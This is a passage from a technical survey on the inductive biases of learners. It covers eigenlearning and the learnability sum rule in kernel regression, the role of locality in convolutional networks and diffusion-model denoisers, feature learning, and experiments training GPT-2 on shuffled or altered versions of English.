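Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average test error with methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a form that is easier to interpret. In their version, each mode has a learnability

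L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ),

which is the fraction of the coefficient v_i that the learner recovers on average. The number κ is the same for all modes, and its value is the one that makes the learnabilities add up to the number of training examples, n. It acts as a soft threshold: the learner recovers most of a mode whose eigenvalue is well above κ and little of one well below it. More examples lower κ, so the learner picks up modes in order of their eigenvalues.

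If the labels contain no noise and training uses no ridge (a penalty on large weights), the average squared error on new inputs is

n / (n − ΣL_i²) × Σ(1 − L_i)² v_i².

The second factor is the part of the target that the learner misses on average. The first factor is larger than 1 because an interpolating learner must fit the training labels exactly, so it attributes the parts it misses to the wrong modes. This factor is largest when the learner concentrates its n units of learnability on just n modes.

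Canatar and colleagues measure how well a task matches a kernel by the share of the target's power in the first k modes, for each k. If two targets are defined on the same inputs and one has a higher share at every k, that target has lower error relative to its total power at every training set size.

### A fixed budget of learnability

The derivation of the error formula is not rigorous, because it assumes that the eigenfunctions' values on random inputs can be replaced by independent Gaussian numbers. But the rule that the learnabilities sum to n is an exact theorem with a short proof. Without a ridge, the learned function f̂ depends linearly on the target f and agrees with it on the training inputs. Training on f̂ instead of f would therefore return f̂ again, so the map from f to f̂ is a projection onto the n-dimensional space of combinations of K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_n). For any projection,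 the overlaps between the functions of a complete basis and their images add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which here is n. With a ridge, the sum is less than n.

In the two-bit case, suppose the learner trains on 00, 01 and 10, and its kernel has a negligible eigenvalue for x₁x₂. It then learns the constant, x₁ and x₂ perfectly, so each has a learnability of 1. If the target is x₁x₂, the learner fits the three training labels with −1 − x₁ − x₂, which predicts −3 for the input 11 instead of 1. The products of target and prediction for the four inputs are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Their average is 0, so x₁x₂ has a learnability of 0. A kernel with four equal eigenvalues would give each function a learnability of 3/4. With either kernel, the four learnabilities sum to 3, the number of training examples.

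The sum rule is a quantitative relative of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible targets, which are so numerous that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. The sum rule needs only one complete basis, and it gives the size of the loss that accompanies each gain. Simon and colleagues also prove that raising one eigenvalue can only help the learner with that mode and hurt it with the others.

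They use the rule to calculate how hard parity is to learn. In any fully connected kernel, when the number of bits d is odd, at least 2^(d−1) parity functions on subsets of the bits are at least as learnable as the parity of all d bits. With n training examples, the rule therefore limits the learnability of the full parity to at most n/2^(d−1). For 21 bits, reaching a squared error of 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

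### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has 1,000 modes, 200 with an eigenvalue of 1 and 800 with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and there are 200 training examples. Then κ has to satisfy

200 / (1 + κ) + 800 × 0.01 / (0.01 + κ) = 200,

which gives κ ≈ 0.216. The learnabilities are about 0.82 in the first group and 0.044 in the second. The first group receives about 165 of the 200 units and the second about 35. The sum of the squared learnabilities is about 137, so the first factor in the error formula is 200/63, or about 3.17.

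If a target has a total power of 1, all of it in the first group, the learner's error is 3.17 × (1 − 0.82)², or about 0.10. If all the power is in the second group, the error is about 2.9. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so the learner does worse on the second target with 200 examples than with none.

For comparison, a kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues gives every mode a learnability of 0.2. The errors for the two kernels are these:

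| Kernel | Target in the first group | Target in the second group | Target spread evenly over all modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 large and 800 small eigenvalues | 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 equal eigenvalues | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column corresponds to random labels, which leave the inputs and the eigenvalues unchanged but spread the target's power over all the modes. The learner still fits every training label, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the difference appears only in the test error. Both kernels have the same total learnability, but their average errors differ. A strong preference helps on some targets and hurts on others, and in this example it helps only if at least 75% of the target's power is in the first group.

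### How well the theory predicts real learners

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on two MNIST digit tasks, using the kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0 from 1 took far fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the target for 0 and 1 had more of its power in the leading modes. The predicted errors closely followed the measured ones. With a different kernel, MNIST and CIFAR10 also had similar eigenvalues, but the MNIST target matched the leading modes much better.

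These tests concern kernel regression itself. Simon and colleagues also tested the theory on actual networks. They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10. The learnabilities and errors agreed well with the predictions. In one experiment they varied the width, and the agreement was good even for networks as narrow as 20 units per layer.

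Larger networks do not stay close to their starting weights, but one can still compute a kernel from their gradients at any moment. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, did this for ResNets that had already trained on ImageNet. They then compared kernel regression with ordinary further training of the whole network, and with a linear model on the activity of its last layer. The test errors, in per cent, were these:

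| Dataset and network | Linear model on last layer | Kernel regression | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

The kernel comes fairly close to the fully trained network. Wei and colleagues also accurately predicted the squared error of kernel regression from the training examples alone, using a 1970s estimator closely related to the formula above. Bounds based on the solution's norm failed. For a ResNet-18 with random weights on Fashion-MNIST, the quantity in these bounds grew with the number of examples while the test error fell. A small norm is therefore a poor guide to test error here, even though kernel regression always picks the solution with the smallest norm.

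They also asked why kernels from pretrained networks predict better than kernels from random weights. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels fall off less favourably, but more of the target's power lies in the leading modes, and this better match makes up for it.

### The data are already in the eigenvalues

It is tempting to assign the eigenvalues to the learner and the coefficients to the world. But the eigenvalues also depend on which inputs are common. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for this dependence. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, a class that includes those of all fully connected networks. The eigenfunctions are roughly polynomials in the principal components of the inputs. A polynomial whose leading term is a product of k components, counting repeats,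 has an eigenvalue of about

c_k × (the product of the variances of those components).

The kernel determines the numbers c_k and the data determine the variances. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both 1, the first principal component has a variance of 0.1, and the hundredth has a variance of 0.001. A quadratic function of the first component then has an eigenvalue of 0.01, ten times that of a linear function of the hundredth. The network learns the quadratic function from fewer examples than the linear one, so which functions count as simple depends partly on the data.

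Karkada and colleagues used this approximation and a measurement of how the true labels decompose into such polynomials to predict test errors on cifar5m, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The eigenvalues depend on the images only through their covariance. Higher-order statistics still matter, because the target's coefficient for a cubic polynomial depends on how the classes differ in their third-order statistics. The approximation is exact in certain limits for Gaussian inputs, and it gets worse as the data become less Gaussian, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data.

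Fully connected networks that did change their features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order, with training time roughly proportional to 1/√λ. The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel therefore still help predict learning order and training time somewhat beyond the limit where the theory strictly applies.

### Locality or shift symmetry?

Convolutional networks have small filters and use the same ones at every position. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, separated the effects of these two properties using kernels derived from networks with one hidden layer. Their targets were random functions that apply one rule to every patch of t neighbouring inputs and add up the results. One learner used a convolutional kernel with filters of size s, and the other used a locally connected kernel, which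 has a separate set of filters of that size for each position.

If the filters are at least as large as the target's patches, and the target is not too smooth compared with the kernel, the test error of both learners falls as

n^(−α/s),

where α measures the smoothness of the target. The total number of inputs, d, doesn't affect the exponent. For α = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with filters of size 3 and 512 times as many with filters of size 9. A fully connected kernel corresponds to s = d, which makes the task hopeless for inputs as large as photographs. Filters smaller than the target's patches fail in a different way: the error stops falling at some level, however many examples there are.

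A locally connected learner has to learn the same rule separately at every position. Using the same filters everywhere avoids this repetition, which divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches but leaves the exponent unchanged. The convolutional advantage in Li and colleagues' example with a single nonzero number is a reduction of this kind. For CIFAR10 images, which have 1,024 positions, sharing filters would still roughly halve the error at any given training set size if α = 1 and s = 9.

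The calculation is partly heuristic, but simulations with about nine inputs agreed with it. Favero and colleagues also found that the error of locally connected kernels on CIFAR10 fell faster with more data when the filters were smaller. This supports locality as the main source of that improvement, at least for networks that behave like kernels and for targets without a hierarchy.

The exponent depends on the filter size s but not on the patch size t. A kernel with filters of size 9 therefore learns no faster when the target depends only on patches of size 3, because its filter size is fixed. Favero's later thesis shows that the kernels of deep convolutional networks can adapt to the spatial scale of the target, although the kernel itself does not depend on the labels.

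### When training changes the kernel

Most networks used in practice learn features, meaning that g(x), and therefore the kernel, changes during training. Whether a very wide network does this depends on the scale of its starting weights, the learning rate and the width, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains. In the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed, generalization depends on how well the starting kernel matches the target. In the other regime, often called rich, the kernel moves towards the target, so the labels shape the bias as well as the task.

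Feature learning doesn't always help. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) compares it with lazy training on training sets of 10,000 images. Convolutional networks tended to do better when they learned features. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, on digits, letters, clothing and CIFAR10 photographs. One exception was MNIST reduced to its ten leading principal components, where fully connected networks also did better with feature learning.

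Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, attribute the harm from feature learning to sparsity. Feature learning can make a network rely on a small number of features, which helps if the target varies only along a few directions. But if the target changes smoothly or not at all along some directions, a function built from few features is too rough. Image classification is an example, because slightly deforming an image rarely changes its class. In his thesis, Petrini reports that training makes fully connected networks more sensitive to such deformations, while convolutional networks learn to ignore them. Whether the data improve or worsen the bias therefore depends partly on the architecture.

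More recent theory describes the changed kernel. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that infinitely wide networks that learn features can still end up as kernel predictors, with a kernel that depends on the training data. For ordinary gradient descent, this requires weight decay, which gradually erases the influence of the starting weights. In the simplified case of a deep linear network with uncorrelated inputs, the kernel grows only in the direction of the training labels. This growth increases exponentially with layer depth, so the kernel changes most in the last layer.

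If training raised the eigenvalue of a target in the second group of the worked example from 0.01 to 1, the formula would give an error of about 0.10 instead of 2.9. This is too optimistic, because the network has to find the right direction from the same limited labels it is fitting. When Lauditi and colleagues trained networks to tell airplanes from cars in CIFAR10, feature learning generally lowered the test error, but the lazy kernel did better in a narrow range of small training set sizes. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for a kernel that has changed for only one training step. With a ridge, the average prediction becomes more accurate, but individual predictions depend more on which examples are in the training set.

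Several papers examine how the change spreads through the layers. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025), if one layer multiplies the eigenvalue of a feature by D, the next layer multiplies the eigenvalues of the feature's m-th power by about D^m. A tenfold increase for a simple feature would then become a thousandfold increase for its cube. This suggests how learning simple parts can make complicated functions learnable. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) models training as a sequence of kernels, one per layer, each built from the simple features of the previous layer that relate most strongly to the labels. This procedure would have nothing to select in the hierarchies that Cagnetta and colleagues' deep networks failed to learn, because the parts of those hierarchies carry no information about the class.

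The kernel can also keep changing after the network has fitted the training set. In grokking, test accuracy improves only long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) attributes this late feature learning to weight decay and derives an equation in which the small remaining error on the training labels drives the kernel towards the task. It also cites experiments in which the kernel's leading eigenfunctions turned towards predictive features as the network began to generalize.

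Theorists do not yet agree on exactly what changes. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) shows that one can describe the same change as a shift towards the target in the distribution of either the weights or the inputs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reviews other proposals. In one, the kernel keeps its original structure and the training data shift the function it has to fit. In another, the network's prior is a mixture of many Gaussian processes, and training changes their proportions. The mixture theory predicts that networks near the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes can adapt their kernels most. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that a general theory will emerge, but they count kernel regression among the solvable special cases and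 say that no unified framework exists yet.

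## Image generators: does locality come from the network or from the pictures?

Locality seems to account for much of the advantage of convolutional networks in classification. It also matters in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Researchers disagree about whether locality in these models comes from the design of convolutional networks or from correlations between pixels in the training images.

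### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to training images and adjust a network, called the denoiser, to recover the originals with as little squared error as possible. To generate a picture, they start from pure noise, move it slightly towards the denoiser's output, and repeat this at lower and lower noise levels. In the deterministic version of this procedure, a model's final picture depends only on the starting noise, so researchers can compare the pictures two models produce from the same noise.

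For a finite training set, there is a formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training error. Let x₁, …, x_n be the training images and y a noisy image with noise variance σ². The squared error is lowest if the output is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability:

D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n, with w_i proportional to exp(−|y − x_i|² / 2σ²).

Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 100 and 110 from y. At a noise variance of 100, their weights are 51% and 49%, so the output is a blend. At a noise variance of 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Each step towards the nearer image increases its weight, so the next step heads more directly towards it. The process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

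A diffusion model can therefore produce something new only if its denoiser departs from the optimum. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classification, where a network can fit its training set exactly and still predict well. They also distinguish novelty, meaning that the generated pictures are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they resemble real ones. A good generator needs both, since even pure noise is novel and copies are faithful.

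Networks depart from the optimum in a systematic way. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs with no image in common. With up to 100 images each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same face, which was in neither training set. Both networks must have departed from their different optima in the same way, so the cause must be something they shared, which could be their design or the statistics of faces.

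### Mosaics of training patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) attributes the departure to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is shift equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the same filters apply everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each restriction.

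With equivariance alone, the model can produce only shifted copies of training images. Locality has a much larger effect because it lets distant parts of a picture come to match different training images. Each output pixel is still a weighted average over the training images, but the weights depend only on how closely the patch around that pixel resembles the patch in the same place in each training image. With both restrictions, each patch can also come from anywhere in a training image. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the result equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the output patch around that pixel. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

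In the simplest example, the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. An unrestricted optimal denoiser would produce only these two images. With the local denoiser, every pixel ends up black or white and must match the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. This rules out a lone black pixel on white but allows vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. There are almost 4.9 million such stripe patterns for an image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up.

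To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For the type of network that the formula predicted best on each dataset, they report a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR10 photographs and CelebA celebrity faces. Their breakdown by type of network gives slightly lower figures for two datasets, at most 0.93 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.90 for CIFAR10. The formula has no trained weights, yet it predicted individual new pictures, not just their average properties.

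The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as the trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves that networks trained on clothing sometimes produced. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture develops into a leg or not without information about how many legs there already are. Patches this small can't ensure that the larger levels of a hierarchy of parts are correct.

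Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which combine information from the whole picture and so violate the assumption of locality. For such a network trained on CIFAR10, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 of the unrestricted optimal denoiser. In the largest group of pictures, the network's version looked like the patch mosaic, except that part of it formed a coherent object.

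These results don't establish that the network's design causes locality. The formula needs a patch size for each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli measured in trained networks. Its good predictions show that the networks behave locally, but that behavior might be forced by their design or learned from the pictures.

### The best linear denoiser

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the pictures. They point out that transformers also generate new images although nothing in their design makes them local, and that even the U-Net, the usual convolutional network, can generally use the whole picture. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages before enlarging it, so its middle layers cover large areas.

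Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, in which each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. Take images with only two pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. These images vary in two independent ways: the pixels can be bright or dark together, with a variance of 1.8, or differ from each other, with a variance of 0.2. These are the principal components. If a component has variance λ, multiplying its noisy value by a gives an expected squared error of (1 − a)²λ + a²σ², which is lowest at

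a = λ / (λ + σ²).

The filter therefore keeps most of a component that varies more than the noise and removes most of one that varies less. For a single pixel, the weight on its own noisy value is half the sum of the two multipliers, and the weight on its neighbour's is half their difference.

| Noise variance | Multiplier, shared brightness | Multiplier, difference | Weight on own value | Weight on neighbour's value |
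|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The neighbour's value is almost as useful as the pixel's own when the noise is heavy, but the filter hardly uses it when the noise is faint. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the filter would give the neighbour zero weight at every noise level.

In varied photographs, correlation declines with distance, so the best linear denoiser gives most weight to nearby pixels. The area it uses shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli's patches do. The rate can be calculated from the power spectrum of photographs, without assuming a convolutional network. Power falls 3.5-fold with each doubling of spatial frequency, so dividing the noise variance by 3.5 doubles the highest frequency the denoiser passes and halves the width of the area it uses.

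### Do trained networks follow the pixel statistics?

To see which pixels a network uses, Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity patterns, concentrated around the output pixel and close to those of the linear denoiser. On CelebA-HQ, where every face is centred and has the same size, the patterns instead depended on the position of the output pixel and could extend to distant but correlated parts of the face, such as from one eye to the other.

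They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 training image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. Because all the pixels of the W vary together, a denoiser can estimate its colour more accurately by combining them. The network learned to do this, and its sensitivity took on the shape of the W, including pixels far from the one it was estimating. This is the strongest evidence that locality comes from the data, because the network's design stayed the same and only the pixel statistics changed. It shows that a U-Net can learn a nonlocal pattern, so its design alone can't explain why it is local on ordinary photographs.

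Networks also seem to have a bias that does not depend on the dataset. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that denoisers trained on photographs break each noisy image down into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, and suppress the weak ones. When they trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, the networks learned most of the better solution but partly kept the wave-like patterns, which made them less accurate.

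Lukoianov and colleagues also built a formula that resembles Kamb and Ganguli's but gives each pixel its own patch, made up of the input pixels to which the linear denoiser gives appreciable weight. This formula requires no measurements on a trained network. They compared it with several alternatives, including the formula from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which also combines training patches but takes their shape from a trained network's average sensitivity. The next table gives the average r² between each prediction and the pictures generated by a trained U-Net without attention. A negative value indicates a very poor prediction.

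| Prediction | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches from anywhere in the image | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches shaped by a network's average sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Patches shaped by pixel covariances | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

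Patches derived from the pictures did best on all three datasets, and letting them come from anywhere in the image did not improve the results. The linear denoiser, which uses only the means and covariances of the images, beat the square patches throughout.

The square patches score far lower here than in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests. The two groups used different networks and, for faces, different image sizes, and one reports medians while the other reports averages. It isn't clear how much of the gap these differences explain, so the table is more reliable for ranking the formulas than for judging how well each describes diffusion models in general. Even the best formula misses much of what the networks do, since it scores only about 0.5 on MNIST, where two trained networks agree almost perfectly (last row).

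A more basic problem is that the linear denoiser has an inductive bias, because it is restricted to linear functions. Without that restriction, the denoiser that minimizes the same error on the same images compares whole images and copies them, instead of using mostly nearby pixels. Pixel covariances therefore determine the shape of the locality only for a learner that is restricted to linear functions or prefers nearly linear ones. Trained networks do seem to have this preference. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) reviews evidence that denoisers become more linear when they generalize instead of copying, though they remain clearly nonlinear at intermediate noise levels.

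In the revised abstract of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the main role of a network's architecture is to capture the locality already present in the data. This conclusion fairly describes the shape of the sensitivity patterns, but it doesn't explain why the network is sensitive to the statistics of the data rather than to the exact training images, which are just as much part of the data.

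Kamb and Ganguli varied both the network and the data, and their results on faces help to separate the two influences. They compared a U-Net with a ResNet in which each output pixel could depend on at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. On digits, clothing and CIFAR10, the formula that best predicted both networks' outputs used patches from anywhere in the training images, with an adjustment near the edges. The same formula best predicted the ResNet's faces. The U-Net's faces were more orderly, and a formula that takes each patch from the same position in the training images predicted them with a median r² of about 0.90. Every output pixel of the U-Net can depend on the edges of the image, which provide information about the pixel's position. The U-Net made full use of this information only on faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, so full use of position depended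 on both the network and the images.

### The same faces with different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, ran the opposite experiment to the one with the letter W. They kept the same 1,000 CelebA faces and the same starting noise, and made small changes to a U-Net's pooling layers, number of channels (filters per layer) and padding. Each additional pooling layer shrinks the image further, so an output pixel can depend on a larger area. Circular padding treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, which removes the network's information about position.

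| U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding | Pictures in which facial features lose their usual positions |

All five networks had access to the same statistics, so statistics alone can't determine whether a model copies, invents or distorts. The size of the area each pixel depends on can't determine this by itself either, because it was the same in the standard network and in the versions with fewer channels and circular padding.

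Levine and Weiss also prove what a model generates under some simple designs. If the denoiser is linear, the generated images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. This is because the best linear denoiser is also the best denoiser of any kind for Gaussian data with that mean and covariance, and a diffusion model with the best denoiser for a distribution reproduces that distribution.

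In the two-pixel example, suppose each pixel is always black or white, coded as −1 and 1, and the two agree in 90% of the images. The variances and the correlation of 0.8 are the same as before. Sampling with the unrestricted optimal denoiser would produce only the black and white pairs in the training set. Sampling with the linear one produces pairs in every shade of grey. Nearly all of these are new, but none are realistic, because the data are not Gaussian.

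Two datasets with the same mean and covariance therefore yield the same linear denoiser. To check this on faces, Levine and Weiss trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, generated a new dataset with it, and trained a second linear denoiser on that. From the same starting noise, the two denoisers produced very similar pictures. They extend the result to denoisers that are polynomials of degree d in the input pixels, which depend only on statistics of the data up to order 2d. For example, a cubic denoiser can use correlations among up to six pixels. On faces, a polynomial of degree 27 produced some near-copies and some new images.

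A second theorem covers linear denoisers with a bottleneck, a layer through which only K numbers can pass. The result is again Gaussian, but it keeps only the K leading principal components of the data. With K = 1, the two-pixel model keeps the shared brightness and loses the difference between the pixels, so both always come out the same. On faces, bottlenecks of 100 and 10 preserved overall shapes and colours but removed fine details, especially at 10.

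For nonlinear networks with a bottleneck of h numbers, the theorem guarantees only that the outputs lie on a surface with at most h dimensions. In an experiment with fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality, a width of 1,000 produced exact copies of the 1,000 training faces, while widths of 500 and 100 produced new pictures with less detail. Locality is therefore not necessary for producing new pictures, although it may still be necessary for producing convincing ones.

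Levine and Weiss conclude that diffusion models succeed only if the denoiser's inductive bias closely fits the distribution of the images it is meant to generate. Their theorems support this for simple denoisers: a linear one succeeds exactly when the data are Gaussian. Their U-Net experiments show only that the architecture matters. Because they use a single dataset, they can't show that the standard U-Net does best because it suits faces. Showing that would require another set of images on which a different version did better. Levine and Weiss also compared the versions by looking at small samples of pictures, without measuring the rate of copying. The comparison doesn't contradict what Lukoianov and colleagues found about sensitivity, which Levine and Weiss did not measure.

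### Training time as a third factor

The same network can also go from generating new pictures to copying its training images if training continues on the same data. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR10 images and recorded when the error on test images began to diverge from the error on training images, which signals the start of copying. The number of training steps before this point was proportional to the number of training images and inversely proportional to the number of images per step. At a given network size and learning rate, copying thus begins after about the same number of passes through the data, however large the dataset is. Training on very large collections usually ends long before that many passes.

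Larger networks began to copy sooner. This complicates Levine and Weiss's comparison, because they trained every network for 500 passes. Their network with four pooling layers may have copied because it reached that stage earlier, and it might have produced new faces if they had stopped training it sooner.

Marion and Wu think early stopping largely explains why large models don't copy their training images. They find it harder to explain what a network learns before training stops and why the result looks realistic. Several factors seem to work together. Fidelity improved with smaller batches, higher learning rates, more images and larger networks, although the last two had opposite effects on when copying began. The usual measures of image quality are of limited help with this question. They compare generated images with real ones as a group, and they gave almost the same values for training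 and test images throughout, even after the model had begun to copy.

Another proposed cause is noise in the training targets. In each training example, the network must recover one particular original, but the optimum is an average over many, and this mismatch might keep the network from reaching it. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a test by Bertrand and colleagues, who trained networks directly on the exact optimum for a closely related type of model. These networks generalized as well as or better than those trained on noisy targets, because they failed to fit the optimum early in the generation process. For images, at least, this suggests that the cause is a limit in what networks learn rather than noise in the targets.

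### Hard limits or graded preferences?

A linear theory also explains much of the agreement between networks trained on different images. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates how the best linear denoiser changes when one estimates the covariances from a limited sample. On average, the effect is the same as using the true covariances with a higher noise level, which suppresses weak components too much and pulls pictures towards the mean. Two large samples of faces have nearly the same covariances, so their linear denoisers nearly agree. Trained U-Nets and transformers followed these predictions qualitatively once they had stopped copying training images.

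*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) shows that the patch formulas of both camps belong to one family. Each formula compares a noisy image with the training images using only some of the pixels, then averages the training images, giving closer matches more weight. The formulas differ mainly in which pixels they compare. Niedoba and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing choice with adjustable pixel weights and tuned them to imitate a network trained on CIFAR10. This improved the fit of all three formulas they tried. Square patches improved most, probably because patches shaped by a network's sensitivity or by pixel covariances were already closer to the best choice. In an example starting from Lukoianov and colleagues' patches, the tuned weights faded gradually with distance and came to resemble the linear denoiser computed from the images.

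This result supports the data-side account of the *shape* of locality, but counts against treating locality as a strict limit. Lukoianov and colleagues had proved that how strongly each visible pixel is weighted in the input makes no difference to a denoiser that is optimal given only those pixels. A formula with graded weights should then have no advantage over one with sharp-edged patches, but it does, so the trained network is probably not an optimal denoiser limited to a small window of pixels. It behaves more like a learner with a soft preference, which gives distant pixels less influence the less they are correlated with the pixel it is estimating.

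## Language models trained on natural and altered languages

The faint letter W changed the statistics of photographs only slightly, but researchers can change the statistics of text much more. They rewrite every sentence of a training set by a rule, then train the same kind of network on the original and on the rewritten text. These networks are language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. Most are transformers, whose attention layers can draw on all the earlier tokens at once.

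These experiments grew out of a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others hold that an innate bias limits which languages a child can learn. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models lack such limits and learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If they were right, the features that distinguish human languages from the altered ones would not help explain why networks learn human languages well.

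### One sentence in eight versions

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim on the BabyLM dataset, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child encounters. For each altered language, they trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, from five different random starting points. The table shows how their rules change the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits the last word into the three tokens "books", "he" and "lf".

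| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | A fixed order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
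| Even–odd | Every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Full reversal | Everything backwards, including a marker R | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Partial reversal | Only the tokens after R backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Counting | The verb's singular ending becomes a marker S, four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

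The reversed and counting languages have their own controls, which keep the English order and include the marker. In the control for counting, S comes directly after the verb.

The usual measure of success is perplexity on sentences outside the training set. For N tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better generalization.

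Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which got easier as the groups shrank from ten tokens to three. Even–odd order was about as hard as groups of three, and English was easiest throughout. The reversed languages differed much less from their control, and the counting languages hardly differed from theirs.

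Kallini and colleagues also measured the probability the networks assigned to the verb marker in its correct place. It was highest with the natural placement, lower when the rule counted four tokens, and lowest when it counted four words. All three networks learned their rule and passed information about the subject from layer to layer in much the same way, but the network with natural placement did so sooner.

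### Harder to learn, or just less predictable?

A random shuffle makes text less predictable for any learner. Nine different tokens can be arranged in 362,880 orders, and specifying one of them takes 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per token. Each extra bit per token doubles the perplexity, so even a perfect predictor's perplexity could rise up to fourfold. The network's poor result on this language is therefore not evidence of a bias.

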